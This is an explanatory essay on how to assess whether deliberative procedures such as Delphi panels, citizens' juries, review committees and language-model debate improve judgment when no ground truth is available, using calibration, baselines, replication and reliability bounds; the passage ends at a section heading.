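# How to tell whether a deliberative procedure improves judgment when there is no ground truth

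## What does "better judgment" mean when nobody can check the answer?

A deliberative procedure is a set of rules under which people or language models exchange reasons or estimates before anyone records a judgment. Court juries, expert panels and forecasting teams all follow such procedures. So do citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery study an issue and advise a government, and multi-agent debate systems, in which several language models exchange answers and arguments before researchers take a final answer. These procedures are meant to improve judgment. People can check whether they do when there is a ground truth, which is an answer that does not depend on the procedure and that anyone can compare with the judgment. For example, a hospital can compare its panel's diagnoses with biopsy results. But many of the questions that go to panels have no ground truth that anyone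 can consult.

Suppose twelve residents must advise their city whether to close a road through a protected forest, a case modelled on the real citizens' jury described in *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005). At first, five want to close the road, four want to keep it open and three are undecided. After two days of hearing witnesses and discussing the matter, ten want to close it, and most say they feel surer than before. The shift towards one view and the rise in confidence don't show on their own that the discussion helped. We would expect both if the better arguments had won, but they could also occur if a fluent speaker had worn the others down or if all twelve had believed the same mistaken witness.

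### Four ways of lacking an answer

The panel's question is really several questions, and they resist checking for different reasons.

We will eventually know how many of the forest's rare birds are left in 2100 if the traffic goes on as it is, but too late to help anyone deciding now. Meanwhile, the panel can forecast things that happen sooner, such as next spring's count of nests, and an observer can score those forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* follows up a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) made forecasts, some of them about risks by 2100. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, all of them short-term, and the next batch resolves in 2030. Delay differs from a lack of data, which a city that has never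 counted the cars on its road can fix by buying a counter. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, lists missing data, timing and observability as separate reasons why a question cannot be resolved.

Suppose the city closes the road and five years later the forest is healthier, but the village at the far end has lost its shop. Nobody will ever see what would have happened had the road stayed open. Asking for forecasts in advance does not easily solve this problem, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains with the example of mask mandates. If forecasters predict the death toll if the government mandates masks and the toll if it does not, the difference may not reflect the mandate's effect, because governments are most likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who firmly believes that masks save lives may therefore still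 predict more deaths with a mandate than without. Similarly, a city is most likely to close a road when the wildlife is already in trouble. Karger and colleagues instead ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, with all else equal. This isolates the policy's effect, but nobody can observe that effect to check the forecasts.

Simulation offers one kind of evidence. Because nobody can re-run history, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested methods for counterfactual forecasting by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with language models. It runs a simulated world up to a chosen moment, gives the models a written report on it, and then replays the world a thousand times from that moment with different random seeds. In the epidemic simulator, it runs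 these replays both with and without a vaccination campaign, so the outcomes are known in both cases. The panel's city could test forecasts the same way with a simulated forest, though the results might not hold for the real one.

A long series of real decisions can also provide some information, even when the results of the rejected options stay hidden. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko 2026) models a government that repeatedly chooses between options while an opposition recommends its own. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and each cares only about appearing better informed. If both choose at the same moment, an observer can score their choices and the visible results to identify the better-informed side in the long run. If one side responds to the other's choice, as oppositions usually do, no scoring rule of this kind works in general.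 Even when both choose at the same moment, with two options no such rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half the welfare that the best decisions would bring. Choosing at random already secures half. Because the method needs a long series of decisions, it offers little help to a city that will decide about this road only once.

People disagree about how much the villagers' access should count against an undisturbed forest, so they disagree about the standard for judging the panel's decision. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer (2017), in *Assessing the epistemic quality of democratic decision-making*, set out why sceptics think nobody can measure the quality of such decisions. Sceptics argue that people dispute which standard is right, and that even if they agreed on one, they would dispute how well a given decision meets it. The consequences of political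 decisions also keep unfolding, so there is no obvious date to assess them. An observer can still check the factual beliefs behind a value judgment, since a panellist who cares most about access may be wrong about how many villagers use the road. They can also check whether the panel's reasons support its conclusion. And people who cannot agree on the best outcome may agree on the worst ones, such as war or famine. Williams (2022), in *The Problem of Political Credibility*, similarly argues that citizens can become reasonably confident that a state avoids harm but probably not that it promotes justice. But few decisions about forest roads risk catastrophe, so agreement on the worst outcomes will seldom help the panel.

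Finally, there may be no fact to get right. Imagine that the city closes the road but keeps one vehicle permit, and that two families have exactly equal claims to it. The education nonprofit Character Lab places matters of judgment between matters of fact and matters of opinion. In a matter of judgment, nobody knows the correct answer, but people can reasonably expect that one exists and that qualified judges will differ only within limits. The choice between the two families doesn't fit that description, because neither family is the correct answer. Some philosophers think no value question has a correct answer, while others think value questions have correct answers that people happen not to agree on. Where there is no correct answer, evidence of accuracy has no meaning, and a test can only gather evidence about the procedure, such as whether both families got a hearing, whether anyone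 rigged the draw between them, and whether the loser accepts the result.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a procedure gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which that result is right, or measures what it is supposed to measure. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate a closely related distinction in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with targets at a shooting arcade. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Another team's shots cluster just as tightly off to one side because its gunsight is bent. From the back, where only the holes show, these two targets look equally good, while a target with widely scattered shots looks bad from either side. We can therefore measure scatter (noise) without knowing the right answer, but we need the right answer to measure a shared deviation from it (bias).

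If the city ran ten separate panels on the same brief and nine recommended closure, it would learn that its procedure is fairly reliable, but all nine might have trusted the same faulty traffic survey. The city would learn more if the panels split five to five on a question with one right answer, because half of them would have to be wrong. The target example assumes that there is something to aim at. John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) of the book that uses the example describes the book's world as "one of bullseyes waiting to be hit", but for the two families and their permit there is only the back of the target, with no bullseye.

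Probability forecasts allow a finer test. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. She can also name a number that she thinks the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, outcomes should exceed such numbers about 25 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues asked 24 language models for such numbers in a simulated strategy game, 150 turns ahead, and the outcomes exceeded them 55.8 per cent of the time on average. Calibration takes many forecasts to establish, and it is not enough by itself. If one in three road closures in the region hurts local trade, a panel that gives every closure a one-in-three chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help distinguish the closures that will hurt trade from those that won't.

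The Brier score penalises both failings. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Say the panel puts the chance that closure will bring more nesting birds within a year at 60 per cent before its discussion and at 90 per cent after:

- If the number of nesting birds rises, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 before and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 after.
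- If it does not rise, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 before and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 after.

Extra confidence improves a forecast's expected score only when it is warranted, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether it was. For a forecast p of an event whose true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and lower is better. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is 0.7, the discussion made the panel's forecast worse, raising its expected score from 0.22 to 0.25. But there is a 70% chance that the birds will increase, and the discussion will then seem to have helped.

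Lee and colleagues can score the first term directly because their thousand replays give a close estimate of q. In the real world, an evaluator has to average over many questions and hope the luck cancels out. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, lists scores published in 2024 from ForecastBench, a standing test built on real-world questions. Members of the public scored 0.121 and superforecasters scored 0.096. These scores mean little unless the forecasters faced comparable questions, because easy questions give everyone a low score.

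### Better than what?

Suppose four members of the panel also estimate how many vehicles use the road each day, and a counter later shows 420. They privately guess 200, 300, 440 and 700. Their errors average 160 vehicles, and the best guess is off by 20. The simple average of the guesses is 410, which is off by 10. The four then talk for an hour and settle on 390, which is off by 30. The group's answer is far better than the average member's, slightly worse than the best member's, and worse than the simple average, which required no discussion.

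Anyone who claims that discussion improved an estimate must therefore specify what the estimate is being compared with. The average member is very easy to beat, even without discussion, because the squared error of a simple average always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses (here, 35,400 − 35,300 = 100). Unless everyone gives the same answer, the simple average therefore has a lower squared error than the members have on average, whatever the subject. The best member is much harder to beat, but that comparison is often unusable because nobody can tell who the best member was when the answer can't be checked.

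That leaves the independent baseline, the combined judgment of comparable participants who did not interact. To build one, the city could draw 24 residents and randomly assign twelve to deliberate. The other twelve would read the same papers and hear the same witnesses but answer alone, and the city would combine their answers by a median or a majority vote. Both groups need the same briefing because otherwise a difference between them might come from the witnesses and not from the discussion. The city would also need many such pairs of groups, because members of a panel influence one another, which makes their twelve judgments closer to one observation than to twelve. A simpler comparison uses the panellists' own private answers from the first morning, but it mixes the effect of discussion with that of two days' reading and a night's sleep. If the correct answer never becomes known, even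 a perfect baseline shows only that discussion changed the judgment, and the city would need further evidence to tell whether it improved.

Real results turn on the comparison just as the vehicle count does. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found, the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individuals, and still gave no evidence of beating the trend line. (That median is not an independent baseline either, since the tournament encouraged participants to try to persuade one another.)

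### Right results and right procedures

All these comparisons assume that a procedure is there to reach a right answer. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, separates procedures by whether there is an independent criterion for the right outcome and whether the procedure is sure to meet it. Perfect procedural justice has both. For example, several people can divide a cake equally by having one of them cut it and take the last piece, since the cutter will cut equally to get as much as possible. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. There is a fact about whether the defendant committed the offence, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that the court finds it, so even a properly conducted trial may convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice there is no independent criterion.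 If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money results is fair. The bets must actually take place; it is not enough that fair betting could have led to the same distribution.

Rawls was writing about justice, but his division also applies to the forest panel. Its forecast about birds resembles the trial, because there is a true answer and two days' discussion can at best tend towards it. The draw for the last permit resembles the bets. People disagree about whether weighing access against wilderness is more like the trial or the bets.

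One kind of argument for deliberation, based on results, is that the procedure is good because its decisions tend to be right by a procedure-independent standard. Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* defines this as a standard logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision. The other kind, based on the procedure itself, is that a decision deserves acceptance, whatever it is, because people reached it in the right way, for instance by giving everyone an equal hearing.

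Someone who wants to know whether the forest panel's two days did any good can look at:

- agreement, within a panel or between separate panels;
- accuracy on checkable questions, whose answers are known or soon will be;
- peer prediction, which scores judges by how their answers relate to other judges' answers;
- changes of mind after balanced information and discussion;
- the consistency of the participants' reasons with their conclusions;
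- process measures, which score how people conducted the discussion;
- experiments with debating language models, which researchers can repeat with and without the debate;
- the fairness of the procedure, judged apart from its results.

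## Is agreement a sign that a group is right?

Agreement is the easiest evidence to collect about a panel because an observer can measure it without knowing the right answer. But members can agree because they each noticed the same facts or because most of them copied a fluent speaker, so the observer needs to know how the agreement arose. The Delphi method is a useful case because its designers tried to let people learn from one another's estimates while protecting them from social pressure.

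### How the Delphi method works

In 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation began questioning experts in several rounds, telling them between rounds how the group had answered. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) lists three faults of ordinary meetings that this procedure should reduce: the most talkative person sways the group, much of the talk serves people's own interests rather than the problem, and members feel pressure to conform.

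Suppose a city wants to know how many nests its forest will hold next spring, and it puts the question to five ecologists:

1. Each ecologist answers a questionnaire alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer. They write 20, 35, 40, 60 and 120.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary. The median is 40, and the middle half of the answers runs from 35 to 60.
3. The organiser asks the two ecologists outside that range to defend their answers or think again, and circulates their reasons without names. The one who wrote 120 has seen a colony on the far bank.
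4. Everyone answers again, this time with 30, 40, 45, 60 and 80. The organiser may repeat the cycle, and then takes the median of the last answers, here 45, as the group's estimate.

There are many variants. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes one with four questionnaires, and some organisers send only the numbers, without the reasons.

In the example, the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 100 nests to 50. The median has moved in the right direction if next spring's count is 70 and in the wrong direction if it is 30, but the ecologists agree equally closely in both cases.

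### Does Delphi make estimates more accurate?

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that tested Delphi on questions whose answers researchers could look up or wait for. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than "statistical groups", for which researchers simply combine members' separate estimates. They did worse in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured group methods.

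If Delphi made no difference, a split as favourable as 12 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times, and one as favourable as 5 to 1 about once in nine. The comparison with statistical groups is therefore the stronger one, and it matters more here because a statistical group is an independent baseline. But a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the gain. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that these often don't describe the relevant conditions.

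Much of the evidence comes from almanac questions, whose answers the participants don't know but can guess at. In Dalkey's 1968 experiments, students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Their first answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. To measure a group's error, Dalkey divided its median answer by the true answer, then took the natural logarithm and ignored the sign. If the true answer is 100, medians of 50 and 200 both have an error of 0.69, because each is off by a factor of two.

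After one round of feedback, 89 of the group medians were more accurate, 51 were less accurate and 80 were unchanged. So 64 per cent of the medians that moved became more accurate. These figures compare each group with its own first round, so they don't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having a second try.

In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) asked 151 students to forecast demographic, economic and political figures up to about six months ahead. They later obtained answers to 32 of their 40 questions. Of the group medians that changed, 76 per cent improved, but the improvement was small. In the groups that gave single estimates, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, so a typical median went from being off by a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 2.6.

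If everyone responded to feedback by moving to the median, the median would stay where it was. But Dalkey found that the people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the centre of the group, they moved towards the people who knew more, and the group's average moved the same way. Dalkey thought this explained only part of the gain, and the rest did not obviously come from argument. In Dalkey's only experiment that compared Delphi with discussion and also circulated reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. Later researchers have viewed sharing reasons more favourably, and some credit Delphi's success partly to feedback that includes them.

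These experiments also directly test whether agreement is a sign of accuracy, and the result depends on when agreement is measured. In the first round, before the students had seen each other's answers, wide disagreement tended to go with large errors. Dalkey and Brown report a correlation between spread and error of 0.39 for almanac questions and 0.63 for forecasts. After feedback, the answers moved towards each other much more than they moved towards the truth. On 29 of the 32 forecasting questions, the error grew relative to the spread, typically by a factor of 1.8. Since the error had hardly changed, the spread must have shrunk by nearly half. Dalkey and Brown call this "overconvergence". Anyone who judged the second-round medians by how closely the students agreed would have trusted them far too much.

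### Consensus by suggestion

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, argued that Delphi artificially produces agreement. He compared it with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the viewer has nothing to compare it with. People who judged the movement alone gave very different estimates, but when they heard one another's answers they settled on a common figure within a few rounds, though the light had never moved. Delphi panels also converge in three or four rounds, and Sackman thought that a panellist who sees the median of the panel's answers has in effect been told the "correct" answer.

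Sackman also doubted that panellists thought hard. As a panellist in one Delphi study, Sackman answered 207 questions about the future of home communications in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and had no confidence in the answers. Sackman also criticised an experiment by Campbell that Delphi's supporters often cited as evidence of its accuracy. Students who used Delphi forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than students who used other methods, and two less accurately. Sackman objected that Campbell's discussion groups were a poor example of how committees work, because they had no leader and a rigid timetable, and that Campbell had not checked whether simply extending past trends would have done as well as either approach.

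Delphi's supporters replied angrily to Sackman's critique. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, records that Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and that a forecasting journal gave a whole issue to responses in 1975. Twiss argued that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support. Sackman himself had admitted that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that it needed more research. OBrien concluded that after 25 years nobody had established the method's validity.

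Sackman seems to have been right that suggestion explains most of the convergence, but wrong that it explains all of it. Sherif's subjects could not know anything about the movement they were judging in the dark room, because there was none. Dalkey's students did know something about telephones and populations. The further their first answers were from the truth, the more they changed them, and this held even among students who started equally far from the median. Suggestion alone would not produce that pattern. But Dalkey also found that the median influenced the students' answers much more strongly than the truth did.

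Many Delphi studies today could not detect the difference, because they treat agreement as the result. *‘More of an art than a science’* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) cites a systematic review of 100 Delphi studies in which the most common definition of consensus was agreement by a certain percentage of the panel. The median threshold was 75 per cent, and thresholds ranged from 50 to 97. Some studies keep running rounds until the panel reaches consensus.

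Suppose eight of twelve panellists, or 67 per cent, endorse a statement. The organiser circulates the result, and one more panellist endorses it, bringing agreement to 75 per cent. The statement is now a consensus if the threshold is 75 per cent, but not if it is 80 per cent. Neither outcome depends on whether the statement is true, and a study that continues until three-quarters of the panel agree is guaranteed to end with that level of agreement.

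Researchers adopted such thresholds partly because they stopped using Delphi mainly for forecasting. The recent studies that Drumm and colleagues list cover questions such as what a pharmacy course should teach or what pharmacists should do in a disaster. No later event will settle these questions, so the organisers cannot score the answers and need some other reason to stop. Sometimes agreement is a sensible goal in its own right. One panel chose the outcomes that trials of prescribing for older people should measure, and such a list is useful only if researchers are willing to adopt it, although a panel can still agree on a bad list.

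### How a panel can become surer and less accurate

When Delphi panels overconverged, their estimates still improved slightly, but by less than their agreement implied. Discussion can also increase agreement while making the group's answer worse, as a short calculation shows.

Let twelve judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error averages zero and has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. To find the error variance of the panel's mean, add up the 12 variances and the 132 covariances between one judge and another, and divide by 12 squared:

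(12 + 132r) / 144 = (1 + 11r) / 12

A shared error moves all the judges together, so their spread around their own mean depends only on the unshared part of their errors. The unshared part has a variance of 1 − r, so the spread, as a standard deviation, is √(1 − r).

Now suppose discussion raises r from 0.3 to 0.6, perhaps because everyone has accepted the same mistaken claim, but each judge is still as inaccurate as before.

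| | Before discussion (r = 0.3) | After discussion (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within the panel | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Error variance of the panel's mean | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Typical error of the panel's mean (square root of the row above) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Typical error if the judges really were independent (spread divided by √12) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The last row shows the error an observer would expect from the judges' answers alone. Before the discussion, the observer would already be too confident, expecting an error of 0.24 when the typical error is 0.60. Afterwards, the expected error falls to 0.18 while the real one rises to 0.80. Adding judges would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.6 even an infinitely large panel has an error variance of 0.6, which is higher than that of the twelve judges before the discussion.

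The calculation assumes that the individual judges don't get any better. If discussion also corrects their mistakes, the panel's mean can become more accurate, but the correction has to be large. With r at 0.6, each judge's error variance must fall from 1 to below 0.57 before the mean is more accurate than it was at the start. The spread would then fall further, to below 0.48. An observer would therefore see the judges' estimates move closer together whether the discussion had helped or harmed.

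The accuracy of the group's estimate also depends on whom people copy. The spread drops to zero whether all twelve judges adopt the panel's original mean or one fluent speaker's view. Copying the mean leaves the error variance at 0.36, while copying the speaker raises it to 1, unless that speaker knows more than the others. This favours Delphi's anonymous median, which draws people towards the centre of the group rather than towards the most fluent speaker. It may also be why Delphi's excessive convergence did so little damage to its estimates.

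### Agreement between groups that never met

Because discussion correlates the members' errors, an observer learns more by comparing separate groups than by looking at agreement within one. Suppose two groups discuss the same case without contact with each other. If discussion brings out overlooked facts, both groups should move towards the same answer. If it only makes the members of each group think more alike, the groups should end up about as far apart as they began.

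In one such test, thirteen board-certified physicians reviewed the hospital records of 95 patients who had suffered serious adverse events, such as kidney failure, linked to abnormal laboratory results. They made 741 reviews in all, rating how far medical care had caused each event and how good the care leading up to it had been. The physicians first rated the records alone, then discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the records again.

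The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means two physicians always give a record the same rating and 0 means two ratings of one record are no more alike than ratings of different records. Within pairs, discussion raised reliability from 0.46 to 0.71 for the cause of the event and from 0.35 to 0.58 for the quality of care. Between physicians from different pairs, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.40 for cause and from 0.14 to 0.17 for quality, so nearly all the new agreement was between partners. Even before discussing a record, partners agreed with each other more than with outsiders, which suggests that they had picked up each other's habits.

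These figures also allow a rough comparison of two options for a hospital that employs two reviewers per record. It could let them confer, or it could average the ratings of two physicians who have never worked together. If all the ratings have equal variance, the averages of two pairs that have conferred would correlate at about 0.47 for cause and 0.22 for quality. For two pairs of strangers who had not conferred, the correlations would be about 0.53 and 0.25. The differences are small and there were only thirteen physicians, but there is no sign here that conferring made the ratings more consistent than averaging alone would.

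Larger panels can do better. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a descendant of Delphi. Physicians using this method rate the risks and benefits of a procedure in many imagined cases, see their colleagues' ratings, discuss the cases in person and then rate them again privately. The researchers recruited three separate nine-member panels for hysterectomy and three for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart. They chose the panel members at random, within categories, from experts nominated by specialist societies.

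Pairs of heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94 to 96 per cent of cases, and pairs of hysterectomy panels agreed in 70 to 88 per cent. These percentages include agreement by chance, which is high when panels call almost every case acceptable. The kappa statistic corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For inappropriate use, kappa was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels. The heart panels' 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks because chance alone would have produced about 90 per cent. Kappa was 0.83 for whether the heart procedure was necessary, where chance accounts for much less of the agreement.

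Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent from panel to panel, as it would if one panel's criteria ruled out 5 per cent of operations and another's ruled out 10 per cent. They concluded that the method might be useful for comparing populations but should not by itself direct the care of individual patients. Other researchers compared panels that met in person with panels that worked only by post, and found kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 for overuse of the two procedures. Postal panels thus agreed with in-person panels about as well as in-person panels agree with one another, which suggests that meeting in person adds little to the result.

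Academic conferences offer larger samples. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, assigns each paper to a small committee of reviewers. They score it separately, read the authors' response and discuss the paper before recommending a verdict. In 2014 the organisers had two independent committees review a tenth of the papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent. One side accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

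The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same average rate, 22.7 per cent, would have disagreed on 35 per cent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Rerunning the process would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Agreement on which papers to highlight was close to chance. One set of committees picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

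On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite verdicts. Someone who saw only one committee's verdict would have taken its unanimity as a sign that the case was clear.

As with the hospital records, discussion did little to bring separate groups closer to agreement. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 after the initial reviews and 0.586 after the authors had responded and the reviewers had talked. The organisers may have missed some convergence, because for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that had given them higher scores, which could have pushed the committees apart.

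When the organisers showed senior committee members what the other committee had written, 48 per cent of the answers attributed the split to the paper being borderline. In another 45 per cent, the members stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof that the other had missed, so at least some of the disagreement was about facts. Much of the rest may have been about taste. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a statistical model to about 6,000 review scores from 2014 and found that, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, about half of the variation reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

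### What replication can and cannot prove

Disagreement between comparable groups sets a minimum on how often they are wrong. If each NeurIPS paper had one right verdict, at least one of the two committees was wrong about each of the 203 papers they disagreed on. Those were 23 per cent of the papers both committees reviewed, so the committees' average error rate was at least half that, or 11.5 per cent. The true rate could be much higher, because both committees could also have been wrong about papers they agreed on.

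For scores and estimates there is a similar limit, which psychologists use when they assess tests. Think of a panel's score as the sum of two parts. The stable part is what comparable panels would give on average, and the rest is chance variation that is peculiar to this panel and unrelated to the truth. Reliability, the correlation between two comparable panels' scores, equals the stable part's share of the variance. Only the stable part can track the truth, so:

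correlation with the truth = (correlation of the stable part with the truth) × √reliability

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the panel's correlation with the truth cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. In related work on expert groups, Dalkey measured how well the medians of randomly chosen groups correlated with each other over twenty questions. The correlation rose steadily with group size, because more of the chance variation cancels out in larger groups.

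A rating's reliability limits how closely it can correlate with the truth, and this limit can be calculated even when the truth is unknown. After physicians discussed the quality of care in pairs, a single physician's rating had a reliability of 0.17 across pairs, so its correlation with the real quality of care cannexceed 0.41. Using the within-pair figure of 0.58 would put the limit at 0.76, which is too high because partners share errors that a third physician would not make. For the same reason, an organiser cannot measure a panel's reliability by how well its members agree after discussion.

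Panels' scores may track the truth much less closely than the agreement between panels allows. The scores of the two NeurIPS committees in 2014 had a correlation of 0.55, which would allow a correlation with the truth of up to 0.74. There is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality, but Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' scores and a measure of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Citations measure influence rather than merit, and a correlation among accepted papers alone understates how well the scores sort all submissions. Still, the reviewers were apparently much better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, which comparing the two committees would not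 have revealed.

High reliability removes the limit, but it doesn't show that the stable part is right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the length of their reference lists. The committees would make identical decisions, but the decisions would be poor. A constant error is even harder to notice. If every panel overestimates traffic on the forest road by 200 vehicles a day, their estimates will agree. If the panels make the same error on every road, their estimates may even correlate perfectly with the true counts, although every estimate is wrong.

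Cortes and Lawrence add that consistent errors can do more harm than random ones. If committees err at random, an unusual paper that one committee rejects may succeed with the next, but it will fail everywhere if they all share a prejudice against that kind of paper. Making a procedure more consistent without knowing whether it is accurate may therefore make its mistakes harder to escape.

Groups that have never met can still have much in common. Shekelle's panellists came from specialist societies' lists, and they had presumably trained in similar ways and read the same journals. Discussion can also push separate groups in the same direction, because groups whose members lean one way often lean further that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarization. Copies of a single language model share even more than colleagues do, since they have the same training.

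OBrien describes a case in which agreement between separate groups raised doubts about the value of experts. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would change American values. Welty later put the same questions to 192 engineering students and then to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences between their judgments and the experts'. Welty questioned whether there was any point in consulting experts, since students who lacked their knowledge had given much the same answers. All three groups may have drawn on assumptions common in America at the time, so their agreement need not confirm the forecast.

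A city that runs several panels on the forest road can guard against some shared errors, such as trust in one faulty traffic survey, by varying what the panels have in common. It could give half of the panels a survey by a different firm, and change the witnesses, the chair and the order of the arguments. If the panels' answers then depend on which survey they read, the city has found a source of error without knowing the true traffic count. If the panels still agree, the city can rule out the particular survey, witnesses and chair as the cause of the agreement, but not a belief that everyone in the city holds.

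## Does success on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Comparing panels with one another cannot expose a mistake that everyone in the city shares, but comparing them with known answers can. The forest panel will never find out whether it was right about 2100. It can, however, estimate last spring's nest counts in other forests, which the organiser has on file. If panels that deliberate do better on such questions than the independent baseline, the city has some reason to trust them on questions it can't check. The argument has two premises:

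1. The procedure improves answers to checkable questions.
2. The questions that nobody can check are relevantly similar.

If both hold, the procedure probably improves answers to the uncheckable questions too. Most experiments on deliberation rely on this transfer argument to matter beyond the questions they test, whether the participants are students answering questions about telephones or language models debating reading-comprehension questions.

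Experiments can establish the first premise. The second is harder, because any two questions are alike in some ways and different in others. The argument works only if the mistakes that the procedure removes on checkable questions are also the ones people make on uncheckable questions, and the procedure adds no new mistakes there.

Suppose the panels' squared error on past nest counts averages 100, with 80 coming from mistakes that vary from panel to panel and 20 from a mistake that all panels share. Discussion halves the varying part, so the total falls to 60, an improvement of 40 per cent. For the count in 2100, the varying part is again 80, but every panel makes the same wrong assumption about the climate, which adds 920. Discussion again removes 40, so the total falls from 1,000 to 960, an improvement of 4 per cent. Sound tests on past counts would therefore lead the city to greatly overestimate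 how much discussion improves the forecast for 2100.

### When members can prove that they are right

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin divided group tasks into intellective tasks, which have a right answer that members can demonstrate to one another, and judgmental tasks, which call for an evaluation and have no such answer. To demonstrate an answer, the group must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. A member who has the solution needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is right.

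Experiments have generally found that one correct member is enough to persuade a group on mathematical problems. On vocabulary and general-knowledge questions, where answers are harder to prove, a correct member usually needs the support of at least one other. On questions of judgment, such as the verdict in a mock trial, the majority usually prevails.

A group's accuracy depends heavily on how many correct members it takes to persuade the rest. Suppose five people each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the right answer alone, and everyone who misses it picks the same wrong one. If one correct member is enough, the group is right 83 per cent of the time. If it takes two, the figure is 47 per cent, and if it takes a majority, it is 16 per cent, which is worse than asking one person. Laughlin and colleagues found that on some code-breaking problems, groups of three to five did better than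 the best of the same number of people working alone. That result gives no reason to expect the same of a group weighing access against wilderness.

Forecasts fall between the two kinds of task. Anyone can check a forecast of next spring's nests when spring comes, but no panellist can prove it beforehand. An organiser who tests panels with logic puzzles will therefore overestimate how much discussion helps their forecasts. A better test uses questions whose answers the organiser can look up but the panellists cannot prove to one another.

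### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

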